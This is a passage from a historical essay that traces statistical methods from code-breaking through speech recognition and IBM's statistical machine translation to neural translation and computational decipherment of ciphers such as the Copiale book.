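Government censors had to approve every publication. Ferguson says that Welch and Baum never wrote an unclassified paper together, and adds, "I say no more about OTHER joint papers!" He does not reveal what problem Welch was solving, or the second problem to which he, Baum and others applied the method. In a lecture, Welch (2003) introduced the models as descriptions of communication channels whose conditions change over time. In its obituary of Welch, the IEEE Information Theory Society lists cryptanalysis among the models' uses. The method came out of a code-breaking institution, but these accounts do not identify any cipher it helped to break.

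### From Princeton to speech

James Baker took hidden Markov models into speech recognition. Rabiner says in *First-Hand* that Baker learned about them by reading Baum's papers, but the Saras Institute lists him as a staff member at IDA from 1963 to 1972, so he had more than the papers to go on. He then went to Carnegie Mellon University and built a recogniser called Dragon. Baker (1975) reported in *Stochastic Modeling as a Means of Automatic Speech Recognition* that it got 83 per cent of the words and 49 per cent of the complete utterances right.

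Dragon was part of a six-year research programme that the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, had started in 1971. Most of the other groups matched sounds against stored templates or wrote rules by hand. Frederick Jelinek, who ran IBM's speech group and attended the programme's meetings, thought Dragon was clearly the best system. He hired Baker and his wife Janet, also a speech researcher, a year before they received their doctorates.

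Until the end of the 1970s, hardly anyone outside Carnegie Mellon and IBM used hidden Markov models for speech. In 1980 IDA got special permission to invite outside researchers to Princeton for lectures by Ferguson and his colleagues. The visitors received a volume of papers known as the Blue Book. Visitors from Bell Laboratories gave their own lectures when they returned, which led Lawrence Rabiner and others to take up the method. Rabiner's 1989 tutorial spread it widely, and by the early 1990s most speech recognisers used it.

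The Princeton researchers also applied the models to written English. In a 1980 paper, R. L. Cave and Neuwirth trained them on text made up of the 26 letters and the space. According to R-bloggers' *Fun with R and HMM's*, a model with two states puts the vowels and the space in one and the consonants in the other, and a patient researcher can interpret models with up to 12 states. The program finds the two groups without being told which letters are vowels, because vowels and consonants tend to alternate. Markov had found the same pattern in Pushkin, but he sorted the letters himself before counting.

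Since the program uses only the positions of the letters, it would work just as well on a text in simple substitution cipher. It would pick out the symbols that stand for vowels, which is a good start for a code-breaker.

### Speech as a noisy channel

IBM began research on speech in 1972 because managers worried that customers might soon have all the computing power they needed, and speech recognition would use plenty of it. Jelinek came for a summer job that year and stayed. His *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* describes the group's methods without mentioning Baum or the Princeton institute.

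Jelinek's group turned a recording into a string of symbols, using one of 200 symbols for each hundredth of a second. They applied the noisy-channel rule, choosing the words W that maximise P(W) × P(A given W), where A is the string of symbols. They called P(W) the language model, a term he says they invented. For P(A given W), they built a hidden Markov model for each word out of smaller models for its sounds. A state can repeat, so the same model fits fast and slow speakers.

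Jelinek traces the rule to information theory. He had studied it at MIT, where he asked Robert Fano to supervise him because he did not dare approach Shannon. His colleague Lalit Bahl had also written a thesis on the subject. "No wonder that we immediately hit upon the diagram", Jelinek writes. The diagram shows speech as a message passing through a noisy channel.

Rabiner says that Baker introduced Jelinek to hidden Markov models, but the two accounts are compatible. The noisy-channel rule could have come from information theory and the training method from Princeton. They fit together easily because, as *Hidden Markov Processes* (Ephraim and Merhav, 2002) defines it, a hidden Markov process is a Markov chain observed through a channel. Information theory was also connected to code-breaking through Shannon's 1945 report, but Jelinek learned it as a theory of communication.

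The word "decoder" also came from communication engineering, where decoding means working out which message was sent over a noisy line, using a code the receiver already knows. Jelinek published a "sequential decoding algorithm" for this purpose in 1969. In 1975 he, Bahl and Robert Mercer called their speech recogniser a "linguistic statistical decoder". The name later passed to translation programs, so it is not evidence that they descend from cryptanalysis.

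Jelinek's group invented "perplexity" because they disliked how ARPA's researchers measured the difficulty of a task. ARPA's measure, the "branching factor", was the average number of words that the grammar allowed next, regardless of their probabilities. Perplexity is 2^H, where H is the entropy per word in bits. A perplexity of 7 means that predicting the next word is as hard as choosing between seven equally likely words. IBM's first test used an artificial grammar with a perplexity of about 7, compared with 2 for ARPA's grammar. IBM's grammar generated sentences like "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol."

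### Turing's formula in a language model

Around 1978 the group moved from artificial grammars to real office letters and needed a language model for ordinary English. The linguist Stan Petrick had offered to "just make a little grammar", but never did. The IBM computer scientist John Cocke suggested trigrams, which predict each word from the two before it, and the group used them.

Many valid trigrams never occurred in the training text. If the model gave them a probability of zero, the recogniser would always make a mistake when someone said one. The group's first remedy was a weighted average of the trigram, bigram and single-word frequencies.

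Katz (1987), in *Estimation of Probabilities from Sparse Data*, used Turing's formula, citing Good's 1953 paper. He left counts above five unchanged and reduced the smaller ones, which freed some probability for trigrams that had not occurred. He divided this probability among them by "backing off" to the bigram model. Suppose "thank you" occurs ten times in the training text, followed eight times by "for", once by "very" and once by "again". The count of eight stays the same, and each count of one shrinks to, say, 0.67. The three words then have probabilities of 0.8, 0.067 and 0.067. The remaining 0.067 goes to all the other words, in proportion to their probability after "you" alone.

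Katz trained the model on about 750,000 words of office correspondence and tested it on 100 sentences. Its perplexity was 88 with trigrams and 117 with bigrams, a difference of about 0.4 bits per word. Two existing methods scored 89 and 91 with trigrams, so the improvement was small, but Katz's model was much easier to build and use. It became part of IBM's real-time recogniser. *Acoustic Markov Models* (Bahl, Brown and colleagues, 1988) describes a version of the group's system, Tangora, with a 20,000-word vocabulary that needed only about 20 minutes of speech from each new user.

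The formula's route from Bletchley to IBM is easy to follow. It passed from Turing to Good, into a public journal and then to Katz. Katz said that the new idea in his method was backing off, not the use of Turing's formula. He could use the formula to calculate how much probability to reserve for unseen trigrams, but he needed the bigram counts to estimate which of them were likely.

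## 1988–2016: Statistical machine translation at IBM and after

By the mid-1980s IBM's speech group had methods that worked, and Jelinek and his colleague Robert Mercer spent their after-lunch walks discussing where else to try them. Jelinek recalls two candidates, machine translation and the stock market. The group began work on translation in 1987. (Mercer and another member, Peter Brown, left in 1993 for Renaissance Technologies, a very successful hedge fund. Jelinek never found out whether it used any of IBM's methods.)

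Translation did not need a new equation. Given a French sentence F, the program had to choose the English sentence E that maximised

P(E) × P(F given E),

which is the noisy-channel rule from speech recognition with different letters. Applied to French, the rule makes a strange assumption. Jelinek writes that it "pretends that the speaker's mind works in English": someone thinks of an English sentence and says it in French, and the program has to recover the original. Weaver had described Russian articles in much the same way forty years earlier.

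The IBM group's *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1990) credits Weaver in its second sentence with proposing the use of statistics and information theory for translation. *The Mathematics of Statistical Machine Translation* (Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues, 1993) adds "cryptanalytic techniques" to the list. But Weaver's memorandum had no equation for the group to borrow, and in Jelinek's account their approach came from speech recognition.

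### The 1990 system

Canadian law requires parliament to keep its proceedings, known as Hansard, in both English and French. IBM obtained about 100 million words of the English text with the corresponding French. A program then matched the sentences by length, without using the words themselves, and produced about three million pairs. In about 99 per cent of the pairs, the two sentences were translations of each other.

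The group built its language model by counting English words, as in speech recognition. To show what such a model can do, they put the words of each of 38 short English sentences in a "bag" and let a trigram model choose the most probable order. It restored 24 sentences exactly and kept the meaning of eight more. Among the failures, "In our organization research has two missions" became "In our missions research organization has two." In this test, statistics could usually distinguish a grammatical order from an ungrammatical one, at least for sentences of up to ten words, although Chomsky had argued that they could not.

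The channel model, which the group called the translation model, had three sets of probabilities. One covered the French words that each English word might produce. Another covered each English word's "fertility", the number of French words it produces. The last, "distortion", covered changes in position. In the pair "John does beat the dog" and *Le chien est battu par Jean*, "beat" has a fertility of two (*est battu*) and "does" has a fertility of zero. *Par* comes from an invisible null word, which accounts for French words that have no English source.

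The program started with every French word equally probable as a translation of every English word, then used EM to estimate the probabilities from 40,000 sentence pairs. It learned that "the" usually becomes *le* or *la*, and that "not" usually becomes two words, most likely *ne* and *pas*. It also gave *bravo* a 99 per cent probability as the translation of "hear", because English-speaking members of parliament show approval by shouting "Hear, hear!" and French-speaking ones shout "Bravo!"

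For the translation test the group used a vocabulary of 1,000 English and 1,700 French words, trained the channel model on 117,000 sentence pairs, and gave the program 73 new French sentences. The decoder could not try every English sentence, so it built up partial translations word by word and extended the most promising ones. The group sorted the results by hand:

| Result | Sentences | Share |
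|---|---|---|
| Same as the Hansard translation | 4 | 5% |
| Same meaning in slightly different words | 18 | 25% |
| A legitimate translation with a different meaning from Hansard's | 13 | 18% |
| Good English but a wrong translation | 11 | 15% |
| Ungrammatical | 27 | 37% |

The group counted the top three rows as successes, for a success rate of 48 per cent. One of them then corrected the output using 776 keystrokes, compared with 1,916 to type all the translations from scratch. They put the saving at about 60 per cent, though this leaves out the time spent reading and thinking. The task was also very easy by their own measure, since a trigram model they were preparing had a perplexity of only about 9 on the English text.

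The table illustrates Booth's objection that a text has no single correct translation. A code-breaker who recovered 5 per cent of the messages would have failed, and the result is respectable only by the looser standard. For example, the Hansard translator translated *J'ai reçu cette demande en effet* as "Such a request was made". The program's version, "I have received this request in effect", is clumsier but closer to the French.

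### Model 1

The 1993 paper describes five channel models of increasing complexity. Model 1 assumes that each French word comes from one English word, and that every English word in the sentence is equally likely to be the source, whatever the positions of the two words. It learns t(f given e), the probability that the English word e produces the French word f. For each English word, these probabilities add up to one.

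Take an English sentence of l words, e_1 to e_l, and a French sentence of m words, f_1 to f_m. In Model 1, the French length has a small fixed probability ε. Each French position is then linked at random to an English word, which produces a French word according to t. Nobody can see the links, so the probability of the French sentence is a sum over all l^m ways of drawing them. For two sentences of 20 words there are about 10^26 ways, but the sum factorises:

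P(f given e) = (ε / l^m) × [t(f_1 given e_1) + … + t(f_1 given e_l)] × … × [t(f_m given e_1) + … + t(f_m given e_l)].

This needs only 20 × 20 = 400 translation probabilities. In 1990 the group had not yet found this shortcut, and had to limit the vocabulary to 9,000 words in each language. (IBM's formula also includes the null word, which turns l into l + 1. The example below leaves it out.)

To train the model, EM divides one unit of credit for each French word among the English words in its sentence pair, in proportion to the current values of t. For each English word, it then totals the credit received from each French word over all the pairs, and divides these totals by their sum to get the new values of t.

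Suppose the whole training text is two pairs, *la maison* / "the house" and *la fleur* / "the flower". There are three French words, so every translation probability t starts at 1/3.

- In round one, all the values are equal, so every French word splits its credit half and half. "The" gets 1/2 from *la* in each pair, 1/2 from *maison* and 1/2 from *fleur*, a total of 2. So t(*la* given "the") is 1/2, and *maison* and *fleur* get 1/4 each. "House" gets 1/2 from *la* and 1/2 from *maison*, so both values are 1/2.
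- In round two, *la* still splits evenly, because "the" and "house" both give it 1/2. But *maison* has a probability of 1/4 from "the" and 1/2 from "house", so it gives 1/3 of its credit to "the" and 2/3 to "house". *Fleur* does the same with "the" and "flower". "The" now has 1 from *la*, 1/3 from *maison* and 1/3 from *fleur*, so t(*la* given "the") is 1 divided by 5/3, or 0.6. "House" has 1/2 from *la* and 2/3 from *maison*, so t(*maison* given "house") is 2/3 divided by 7/6, or 0.57.

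From round three *la* starts to favour "the" as well, and the gap widens:

| Round | t(*la* given "the") | t(*maison* given "house") | t(*la* given "house") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

With more rounds, the values in the middle two columns approach 1. "The" spreads its probability over three French words and "house" over only two, so "house" is the better explanation of *maison*. As more of the probability for "house" shifts to *maison*, less remains for *la*, and "the" becomes the better explanation of *la*. Knight solved his cryptogram in a similar way, using each tentative letter to test the others, but EM never commits to a guess, so it never has to backtrack.

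The other models add what Model 1 leaves out:

| Model | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 2 | The probability of a link depends on the positions of the two words and the lengths of the sentences |
| 3 | Each English word has its own fertility |
| 4 | Words that form a phrase tend to move together |
| 5 | Two French words can no longer land in the same position |

Model 1's likelihood has only one peak, so EM ends in the same place from any starting guess without zeros. With the later models, EM can get stuck on a lower peak, so the IBM group trained the models in order, starting each from the results of a simpler one. They used 1,778,620 sentence pairs, with 42,005 English words and 58,016 French ones. These vocabularies allow 2.4 billion word pairs, of which about 25 million occurred in the same sentence pair. After twelve rounds of training, only 1.7 million word pairs still had a probability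 large enough to store, an average of about 39 French words for each English one.

The paper credits Baum with the first proof that this kind of procedure converges. The first statistical translation system thus used a training method that came from the Princeton code-breaking institute by way of speech recognition.

### Hansard as a Rosetta Stone

Code-breakers sometimes have a message in both its plain and its enciphered form, which they call known plaintext. This makes a simple substitution cipher trivial to break. Someone who has both HELLO KITTY and NMYYT BUXXQ can read off eight letters of the key without any statistics.

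Hansard gave IBM a huge amount of known plaintext. Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1988) say in the abstract of their first paper, *A Statistical Approach to Language Translation*, that the method depends on large texts paired with their translations. The AI researcher Yorick Wilks (1993), in *Developments in MT Research in the US*, called Hansard "the Rosetta Stone, one might say, of modern MT." The Rosetta Stone carries the same decree in Greek and in two Egyptian scripts, and scholars used the Greek to work out the hieroglyphs.

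Weaver had suggested something much harder than IBM's approach, which learned from existing translations. Gilman, the solver in Weaver's Turkish story, had one short ciphertext and no translations, and none of Weaver's four proposals involves learning from them. IBM's success is therefore weak evidence about whether code-breaking without translations would have worked.

Even with known plaintext, the problem was harder than a cipher. The training data paired sentences but not words, as if a code-breaker had the right plaintext with its letters shuffled, so the program needed EM. The table of t values it learned gave probabilities, whereas a cipher key gives one answer for each symbol. The program therefore still had to choose among possible translations of a new sentence, and the language model helped it do so, as in ordinary code-breaking.

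The translation probabilities describe the training text rather than French and English in general. The probability that "the" becomes *le* was 0.61 in the 1990 paper and 0.50 in the 1993 one because the training sentences were different. The 1993 paper describes its numbers as "not constants of nature". In *Whether Something Works*, the media scholar Christine Mitchell traced one of the IBM researchers' favourite finds, the link between "starred" and *marquées d'un astérisque*, to the printed Hansard of 6 May 1974, where it refers to a parliamentary convention for marking questions that members answer orally. She also found that the French page misnumbers question No. 63 as No. 43, so the known plaintext contained errors.

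Hansard suited the code-breaking picture in one respect. Members of parliament speak whichever language they like, and translators supply the other. When a member had spoken in English, the French sentence had an English original, as the equation assumes. When a member had spoken in French, the assumption was false, but the training treated both cases alike. The IBM researchers call the equation "fanciful at best" as a picture of how people translate, but argue that this doesn't matter, because with good enough probabilities it could still produce translations of any desired quality.

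### The reception

Brown and colleagues submitted their 1988 paper to COLING, the main international conference on computational linguistics. Jelinek reprints part of an anonymous review, dated 1 March 1988. The reviewer conceded that Weaver had recognised the validity of a statistical approach as early as 1949, but wrote that it was "universally recognized as mistaken by 1950" and that "The crude force of computers is not science." Brown kept the review on his office wall. The conference accepted the paper, as Andy Way points out in *A critique of Statistical Machine Translation*, and it appears in the proceedings. Jelinek mistakenly calls the review a rejection.

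The reviewer's history was wrong, because by 1950 nobody had tried Weaver's cryptographic idea, and Chomsky and Bar-Hillel had not yet objected to it. The IBM papers contain a similar mistake, the claim that researchers soon abandoned the approach, when hardly anyone had taken it up.

Brown also presented the work in 1988 to a conference of translation researchers, almost all of whom worked on rule-based systems. Way collected their memories. Pierre Isabelle, a Canadian researcher, recalled people shaking their heads and grunting in disbelief or even hostility. He thought Brown had said that statistics was about to eradicate rule-based translation research, but he wasn't sure Brown had said it at that meeting. Brown denied this and said he had wanted to provoke debate without antagonising anyone. Walter Daelemans reported that others dismissed the system as a return to word-for-word translation,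 which he thought was probably fair at the time.

Way argues that the group's writing changed as it gained ground. The 1988 paper was conciliatory and promised to keep "an open mind" about grammar, while the 1993 paper assumes knowledge of Lagrange multipliers and, in Way's view, drops any pretence of addressing people outside statistics. Brown replied that none of them had a background in linguistics and that they wanted to set up the mathematics so linguists could build on it. The 1993 paper partly supports him, since it explains its ideas in words before giving the equations and ends by saying that the group doesn't intend to ignore or replace linguistics.

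By 1992 the two sides were arguing in public. That year's machine translation conference in Montreal was subtitled "Empiricist versus Rationalist Methods in MT", with the statisticians as the empiricists and the rule-writers as the rationalists. In his keynote, Mercer asked whether rationalist translation was "another cargo cult or just plain snake oil". The IBM group's conference paper presented some of its points through Salviati and Simplicio, characters in Galileo's dialogue on the motion of the earth. The conference closed with a mock medieval disputation in which each speaker had to defend the opposing side.

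Mitchell's account, based on a recording of the debate, makes the two camps look closer together than their slogans suggest. Graeme Hirst, arguing for the empiricists, said that researchers should "study translators, and not translations." Kenneth Church, for the rationalists, warned that the statisticians' wrong answers were easy to produce. Geoffrey Sampson objected to researchers discarding what people already know and then being surprised when a program finds that "starred" goes with an asterisk. Martin Kay ended by complaining that both sides left out how readers react to a translation.

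Mitchell adds that the statistical systems won partly because the standard for judging them changed. The US defence research agency, DARPA, was funding several translation projects, and the head of its programme wanted to compare algorithms without involving human translators. Church and a colleague recommended finding uses for "crummy" translation and readers willing to accept it. Mitchell's point is fair as it applies to the market, but Wilks reports that the DARPA tests did include human translators as a control.

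### Wilks and the stone soup

The most detailed criticism came from Wilks, who gave the other keynote in Montreal. He saw IBM's work as a continuation of Weaver's idea that a foreign language is "a code to be cracked". He compared the system to stone soup, after the folk tale in which a traveller claims to make soup from a stone but borrows all the other ingredients. He argued that purely statistical methods had stalled at translating about 40 per cent of sentences acceptably. IBM had then added tables of word endings, word senses and grammatical rearrangements, and he credited the system's quality to these additions.

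In its 1992 paper, the IBM group rearranged French and English sentences to make them more alike before applying statistics, using familiar facts such as how questions invert their word order. The group defended this by saying it took "a purely pragmatic attitude" and kept whatever improved the results. Mercer could be just as offhand about the whole project. When Sergei Nirenburg of Carnegie Mellon asked him how he would deal with the system's 15 per cent error rate, he answered, according to Language Industry Monitor's *IBM* (1992), "I don't know whether MT will be a success or not."

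Wilks gave several reasons for expecting a ceiling. One was that English is about 50 per cent redundant, which he thought might explain why IBM got about half its sentences right. But Shannon's figure measures how predictable English is, and has no direct bearing on how many sentences a program can translate. Wilks's stronger argument was that trigrams cannot connect words far apart. His example was "The soldiers fired at the women and I saw several fall." A translator into a language with grammatical gender has to know that the women fell, and Wilks could not imagine how a serious statistical method would determine this.

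Wilks admitted that enough text would in principle cover any case. He wrote that generating novels would be trivial if chains of 75,000 words were possible, but that chains of more than three words were not practical. Today's language models can take in more than 75,000 words at a time and work out who fell in the example. They are statistical but do not count chains of words, so Wilks was right about trigrams but wrong to extend his objection to all statistical methods.

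Wilks reports that in DARPA's trials IBM's system, Candide, did significantly worse than SYSTRAN, an established rule-based system, on texts that neither had trained on, and was less consistent. He noted that SYSTRAN had taken about as long as Candide to reach Candide's level. Ney (2013), a German researcher in speech and translation, says that Candide was comparable to SYSTRAN in the 1994 trial. Wilks ended by thanking IBM for showing other researchers that they had neglected the question of how a machine gets its knowledge.

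He also pointed out that few languages had anything like Hansard. The web eased that problem. *Inside Google's Age of Augmented Humanity* (Roush, 2011) describes how Google hired the translation researcher Franz Och in early 2004. Och had been short of computing power, and Google could offer him its data centres and a crawler that collected translated pages. By 2013, Google's translation service covered 63 languages, according to VideoLectures' *Machine Translation at Google* (2013).

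### From phrases to neural networks

The systems of that period translated phrases. IBM's models let one English word produce several French words but not the reverse, so "to go" could not jointly produce *aller*. A phrase-based system uses IBM-style word links to find matching runs of words in the parallel text, and stores each pair of runs with its frequency. To translate, it cuts the new sentence into runs it has seen, looks up their translations, and tries them in different orders while a language model scores the English. DeNero's *Large-Context Models for Large-Scale Machine Translation* describes this as "stitching together fragments of example translations."

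These systems had already departed from the noisy-channel rule. Their designers usually scored each phrase in both directions, French given English and English given French, added other scores such as a penalty for length, and tuned each score's weight on test sentences. These changes produced better translations, though Bayes' theorem does not justify them.

Neural networks removed the channel model altogether. In 2014 groups at Google and the University of Montreal trained networks to predict an English or French translation directly, one word at a time, and Google began moving its public service to a neural system in 2016. For French into English, such a network computes

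P(e given f) = P(e_1 given f) × P(e_2 given f and e_1) × P(e_3 given f, e_1 and e_2) × …

Each factor is the probability of the next English word, given the whole French sentence and the English so far, so this is a language model that also takes the French sentence as input.

The 1993 paper had explained that the group did not estimate P(e given f) directly because its models were too crude. They were "spraying probability all over the place", most of it on strings that are not sentences. This did no harm in a model of French given English, because the French sentence is already there and the program never has to produce one. Used to model English given French, the same models would have produced jumbled English, so the group needed a separate language model to favour well-formed sentences. A network that has learned English word order along with translation doesn't need one.

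Neural systems dropped the channel model and, with it, the hidden English message. They do not assume that the French writer was thinking in English, so Booth's objection no longer applies. A neural network learns which translations are likely, and there can be many good ones. The word "decoder" survived as the name for the part of the network that writes the translation. Something like the word links survived too. The Montreal network produces each new word using a weighted mixture of the words in the original sentence, with weights that add up to one, much as Model 1 divides the credit for a French word among the English words.

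The new neural systems depended on parallel text even more than IBM's had. The noisy-channel rule combined a translation model with a language model, and the language model could be learned from English text alone, which is plentiful. A code-breaker without any known plaintext relies on the same kind of model. There is no obvious way to use untranslated English text to train a network that only maps French sentences to English ones.

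## 1999–2026: Programs that decipher codes and lost scripts

Code-breakers rarely have a parallel text, and neither do archaeologists with an inscription that nobody can read. In the late 1990s Kevin Knight, who also studied IBM-style translation models, began trying the same statistical methods on such problems. In *A Computational Approach to Deciphering Unknown Scripts*, Knight and Yamada (1999) studied the case of an unfamiliar script that writes a known language, as Linear B turned out to write an early form of Greek. They wanted a program to "make the text speak" by working out which sound each character stands for, so that a speaker of the language could understand the result by ear.

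They tested the idea on Spanish, pretending not to know how Spanish spelling works. The program had the first page of *Don Quixote* and a table of how often each run of three sounds occurs in Spanish. It treated the letters as a cipher for the sounds and used EM to estimate which letter each sound produces. After one round of EM, Spanish speakers who heard a synthesiser read out the result said it was like someone speaking Spanish "but using words I don't know." After fifteen rounds they could follow it easily, and the best version got 96 per cent of the sounds right. Most errors came from assuming that each sound produces one letter, which made the program read the *ch* in "Mancha" as two sounds, for example.

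### Learning a key with EM

In 2006 Knight and colleagues applied the method to a letter cipher. They treated the cipher as a hidden Markov model and fixed its table of English letter pairs in advance, so the program had to learn only the substitution table, which lists how likely each plaintext letter is to become each cipher letter.

Every entry in the table starts at 1/26, except that a space in the ciphertext always stands for a space. The program then repeats the Baum–Welch cycle. If a certain Q is an e with probability 0.7, for example, the program adds 0.7 to its count of Qs that stand for e, and it uses these counts to make the next table. After enough rounds, the program picks the most probable plaintext.

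In the first round the table contains no information, so all the evidence comes from the spaces. If a symbol often ends a word, the program gives it more credit as e, s, t or d, which often end English words, and hardly any as j or v. The table is then slightly uneven, and the next round can use these differences to interpret the neighbouring symbols.

The test message was 417 letters from an encyclopedia article. The first attempt got 68 of them wrong and began "wecitherkent is the analysis of wocoments pritten in ancient buncquges", where the original has "decipherment", "documents written" and "languages". The group then improved the language model and the final choice of plaintext:

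| Language model | Final choice of plaintext | Wrong letters out of 417 |
|---|---|---|
| Letter pairs from 70,000 characters of news | Standard | 68 |
| Letter pairs from 1.5 million characters | Standard | 64 |
| The same, smoothed | Standard | 62 |
| The same, smoothed | Channel probability cubed | 42 |
| Letter triples from 1.5 million characters | Standard | 32 |
| The same | Channel probability cubed | 15 |
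| The same, smoothed | Channel probability cubed | 10 |

Cubing means choosing the plaintext p that maximises P(p) × P(c given p)³. EM tends to produce a substitution table that spreads probability across several options, and the language model then outweighs some of the table's correct guesses. Cubing gives the table more weight. Bayes' theorem doesn't justify this, or the extra weights in phrase-based translation, but cubing improved results on several problems.

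More rounds of EM always made the ciphertext more probable under the model, but with the weaker language models they eventually made the decipherment worse. EM found roughly the right key early on, then changed it to make the letter pairs match their expected frequencies. The group got a perfect solution by using the ten-error version to find related English texts on the web, retraining the language model on those, and deciphering again. The final error rate of 2.4 per cent is optimistic because, as the group points out, they adjusted the method on the same message they used to measure it.

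They also worked on a real problem of this type. Many Hindi web pages used private encodings of the script, and for some of them nobody had a conversion table. The translation researchers treated a page of song lyrics as enciphered standard Hindi and applied the Princeton institute's training method to it. Their model let each character produce one or two bytes, a simplified form of the "fertility" in IBM's Model 3. Using one or other of two language models, they deciphered 31 of 59 test words perfectly.

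The same program could identify the language of the plaintext, the first operation on Friedman's list. Knight and colleagues built models of 80 languages from translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, enciphered a passage of *Don Quixote*, and ran EM with each model. They ranked the languages by how well each trained model predicted the ciphertext, measured by perplexity. Spanish came first at 166.3, followed by Galician (168.8), Portuguese (169.1) and Kurdish (169.3).

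The experiment also bears on Weaver's story, in which Gilman supposedly solved a Turkish message with English letter statistics. With English letter pairs, Knight's program made 4,116 errors on the Spanish passage, compared with 434 for the Spanish model, and produced strings like "wizaris asive bec uitedundl". English statistics therefore probably would not have solved a Turkish message enciphered by simple substitution, though Prager said the message used another kind of cipher.

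### How much ciphertext a program needs

In a simple substitution cipher, no two plaintext letters share a cipher letter. Knight and colleagues left this rule out because most of the problems they cared about don't obey it. They used EM, which can settle on a key that is not the most probable. Ravi and Knight (2008), in *Attacking Decipherment Problems Optimally with Low-Order N-gram Models*, enforced the rule and replaced EM with a search guaranteed to find the most probable key.

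They turned each cipher into an integer program, a problem of finding whole numbers that minimise a total while satisfying a list of constraints. Here each number is 0 or 1. Some describe the key, such as whether Q stands for a, and the rest describe the plaintext, such as whether its fifth and sixth letters are q and u. The constraints give every letter exactly one partner, make the letter pairs join up into a single text, and make the text agree with the key. The total is the sum of −log P over the chosen letter pairs, which is smallest for the most probable text. A commercial solver took about 50 seconds on a 32-letter cipher using letter pairs and 450 seconds using triples.

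On a 52-letter cipher from a textbook, EM with letter pairs got 85 per cent of the letters wrong and the exact method got 21 per cent wrong. On a 414-letter cipher, they got 10 per cent and 0.5 per cent wrong. The exact method always finds the key that the language model scores highest, so its remaining errors come from a weak language model or a short message.

Ravi and Knight then solved 50 ciphers at each of several lengths, from 2 letters up to 256. Using the frequencies of letter triples worked well on messages of about 64 letters or more, without any information about words or grammar. Using single-letter frequencies worked badly, and the results improved only slowly as the messages grew longer.

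They compared this with Shannon's unicity distance, which divides the size of the key (88.4 bits) by the redundancy that the language model can detect:

| Language model | Entropy, bits per letter | Redundancy | Predicted length needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single letters | 4.19 | 0.51 | 173 letters |
| Pairs | 3.51 | 1.19 | 74 letters |
| Triples | 2.93 | 1.77 | 50 letters |

To check the predictions, they sampled up to 100,000 plausible plaintexts around the best one for each cipher and measured the remaining uncertainty. Some remained at the predicted lengths, and 173 letters were generally not enough to identify the plaintext from single-letter frequencies. One likely reason is that Shannon's shortcut treats wrong keys as if they produced random strings. Many wrong keys only swap two rare letters, which changes a letter or two and leaves a text that looks almost as English as the right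 one.

Ravi and Knight had translation in mind. They wrote that people new to statistical translation tend to ask how much data it needs and whether it can work without parallel text, and that Shannon had worked on such questions for codes in the 1940s. Nearly sixty years after Weaver's memorandum, translation researchers were applying Shannon's mathematics of cryptography to translation.

Length matters for scripts too. Knight and Yamada deciphered Japanese text written entirely in kana, a set of about 80 characters that stand for syllables. They gave the program different amounts of it:

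| Sentences | Sounds correct |
|---|---|
| 200 | 99% |
| 100 | 97.5% |
| 50 | 96.2% |
| 20 | 82.2% |
| 5 | 48.5% |

The method failed on Chinese, getting only 22 per cent of syllables right in a document of 1,900 phrases and sentences. Guessing the most common syllable every time would have got 3.2 per cent right. The text had 2,113 different characters, many of them too rare to decipher, and the group had to prune the language model heavily to make the computation possible.

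### Why finding the best key is hard

By 2013 researchers had attacked substitution ciphers with EM, integer programming and several other kinds of search. *Decipherment Complexity in 1:1 Substitution Ciphers* (Nuhn and Ney, 2013) explained why no method was clearly best.

With a one-letter language model, the best key is easy to find. If symbol f occurs N_f times and the key turns it into the letter φ(f), the best key maximises the sum of N_f × log P(φ(f)) over all the symbols. Al-Kindi's method of matching by rank does this, because swapping two letters so that the more common symbol gets the rarer one always lowers the sum. The key that scores best is still usually wrong, as it was for Knight's cryptogram about the car mechanic.

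With letter pairs, the key has to maximise the sum of

N_(f,g) × log P(φ(g) given φ(f))

over all pairs of symbols f and g, where N_(f,g) counts how often g follows f. Now the value of each guess depends on the others. Nuhn and Ney showed that this is the same as the quadratic assignment problem, a classic puzzle about where to put factories. Each pair of factories exchanges a certain amount of goods, each pair of sites is a certain distance apart, and the planner wants to keep the total cost of transport down. Symbols play the part of factories and letters the part of sites.

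The problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for a large family of difficult problems, including the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest tour of a set of cities. That problem can be written as a cipher in which each symbol of the message occurs once, as in ABCD, and the plaintext letters are cities. The key sets the order of the cities, and the most probable plaintext is the shortest tour.

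This result concerns the worst case as the alphabet grows. Ravi and Knight's solver can still handle a newspaper cryptogram, whose alphabet has only twenty-six letters. The result matters much more for Weaver's idea, because a word code has thousands of symbols. A library may hold enough Russian to determine the key to such a code, but nobody can count on a program to find it. In practice, researchers use searches that usually do well, such as running EM from a great many random starting points and keeping the best result.

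### The Copiale cipher

The best-known success of this work was deciphering a 105-page book from the East Berlin Academy. It has about 75,000 handwritten characters, made up of about 90 different Roman letters, Greek letters and abstract signs. The only unencrypted text was "Copiales 3" and "Philipp 1866", though press reports dated the book to the late eighteenth century. In *The Copiale Cipher*, Knight, Megyesi and Schaefer (2011) describe how they read it, including their mistakes.

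They typed out 16 pages, or 10,840 characters. A program then counted how often each symbol came before or after every other symbol, and grouped symbols with similar counts. The unaccented Roman letters formed one group, and the five vowels with circumflexes formed another.

They first thought that only the Roman letters carried the message and that the other symbols were padding. They removed those symbols and ran the 2006 program on what was left, trying German, English, Latin and forty other languages, but no language stood out.

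Next they guessed that the cipher was homophonic, meaning that the sender can choose between several symbols for the same plaintext letter. Giving the common letters more symbols flattens the frequencies and makes counting less useful. The program had solved an artificial cipher of this kind, but on the Copiale book it produced nonsense in every language. The team decided to concentrate on German because it scored very slightly better than the rest, the book was in Germany, and "Philipp" has the German double p.

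From there they worked largely by hand. In German, c is almost always followed by h. One cipher symbol was almost always followed by a particular other symbol, so they took the two for c and h. The most common three-symbol sequence began with this pair, and *cht* is common in German, so they took the third symbol for t. They withdrew any guess that produced unlikely letter combinations. The program's groups were now very useful because a value for one symbol suggested the same value for others in its group. All five circumflexed vowels turned out to stand for e.

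After more than fifty substitutions, one line read CEREMONIE, then a Roman letter of unknown meaning, then DER. The team realised that the Roman letters were spaces, the opposite of their first theory.

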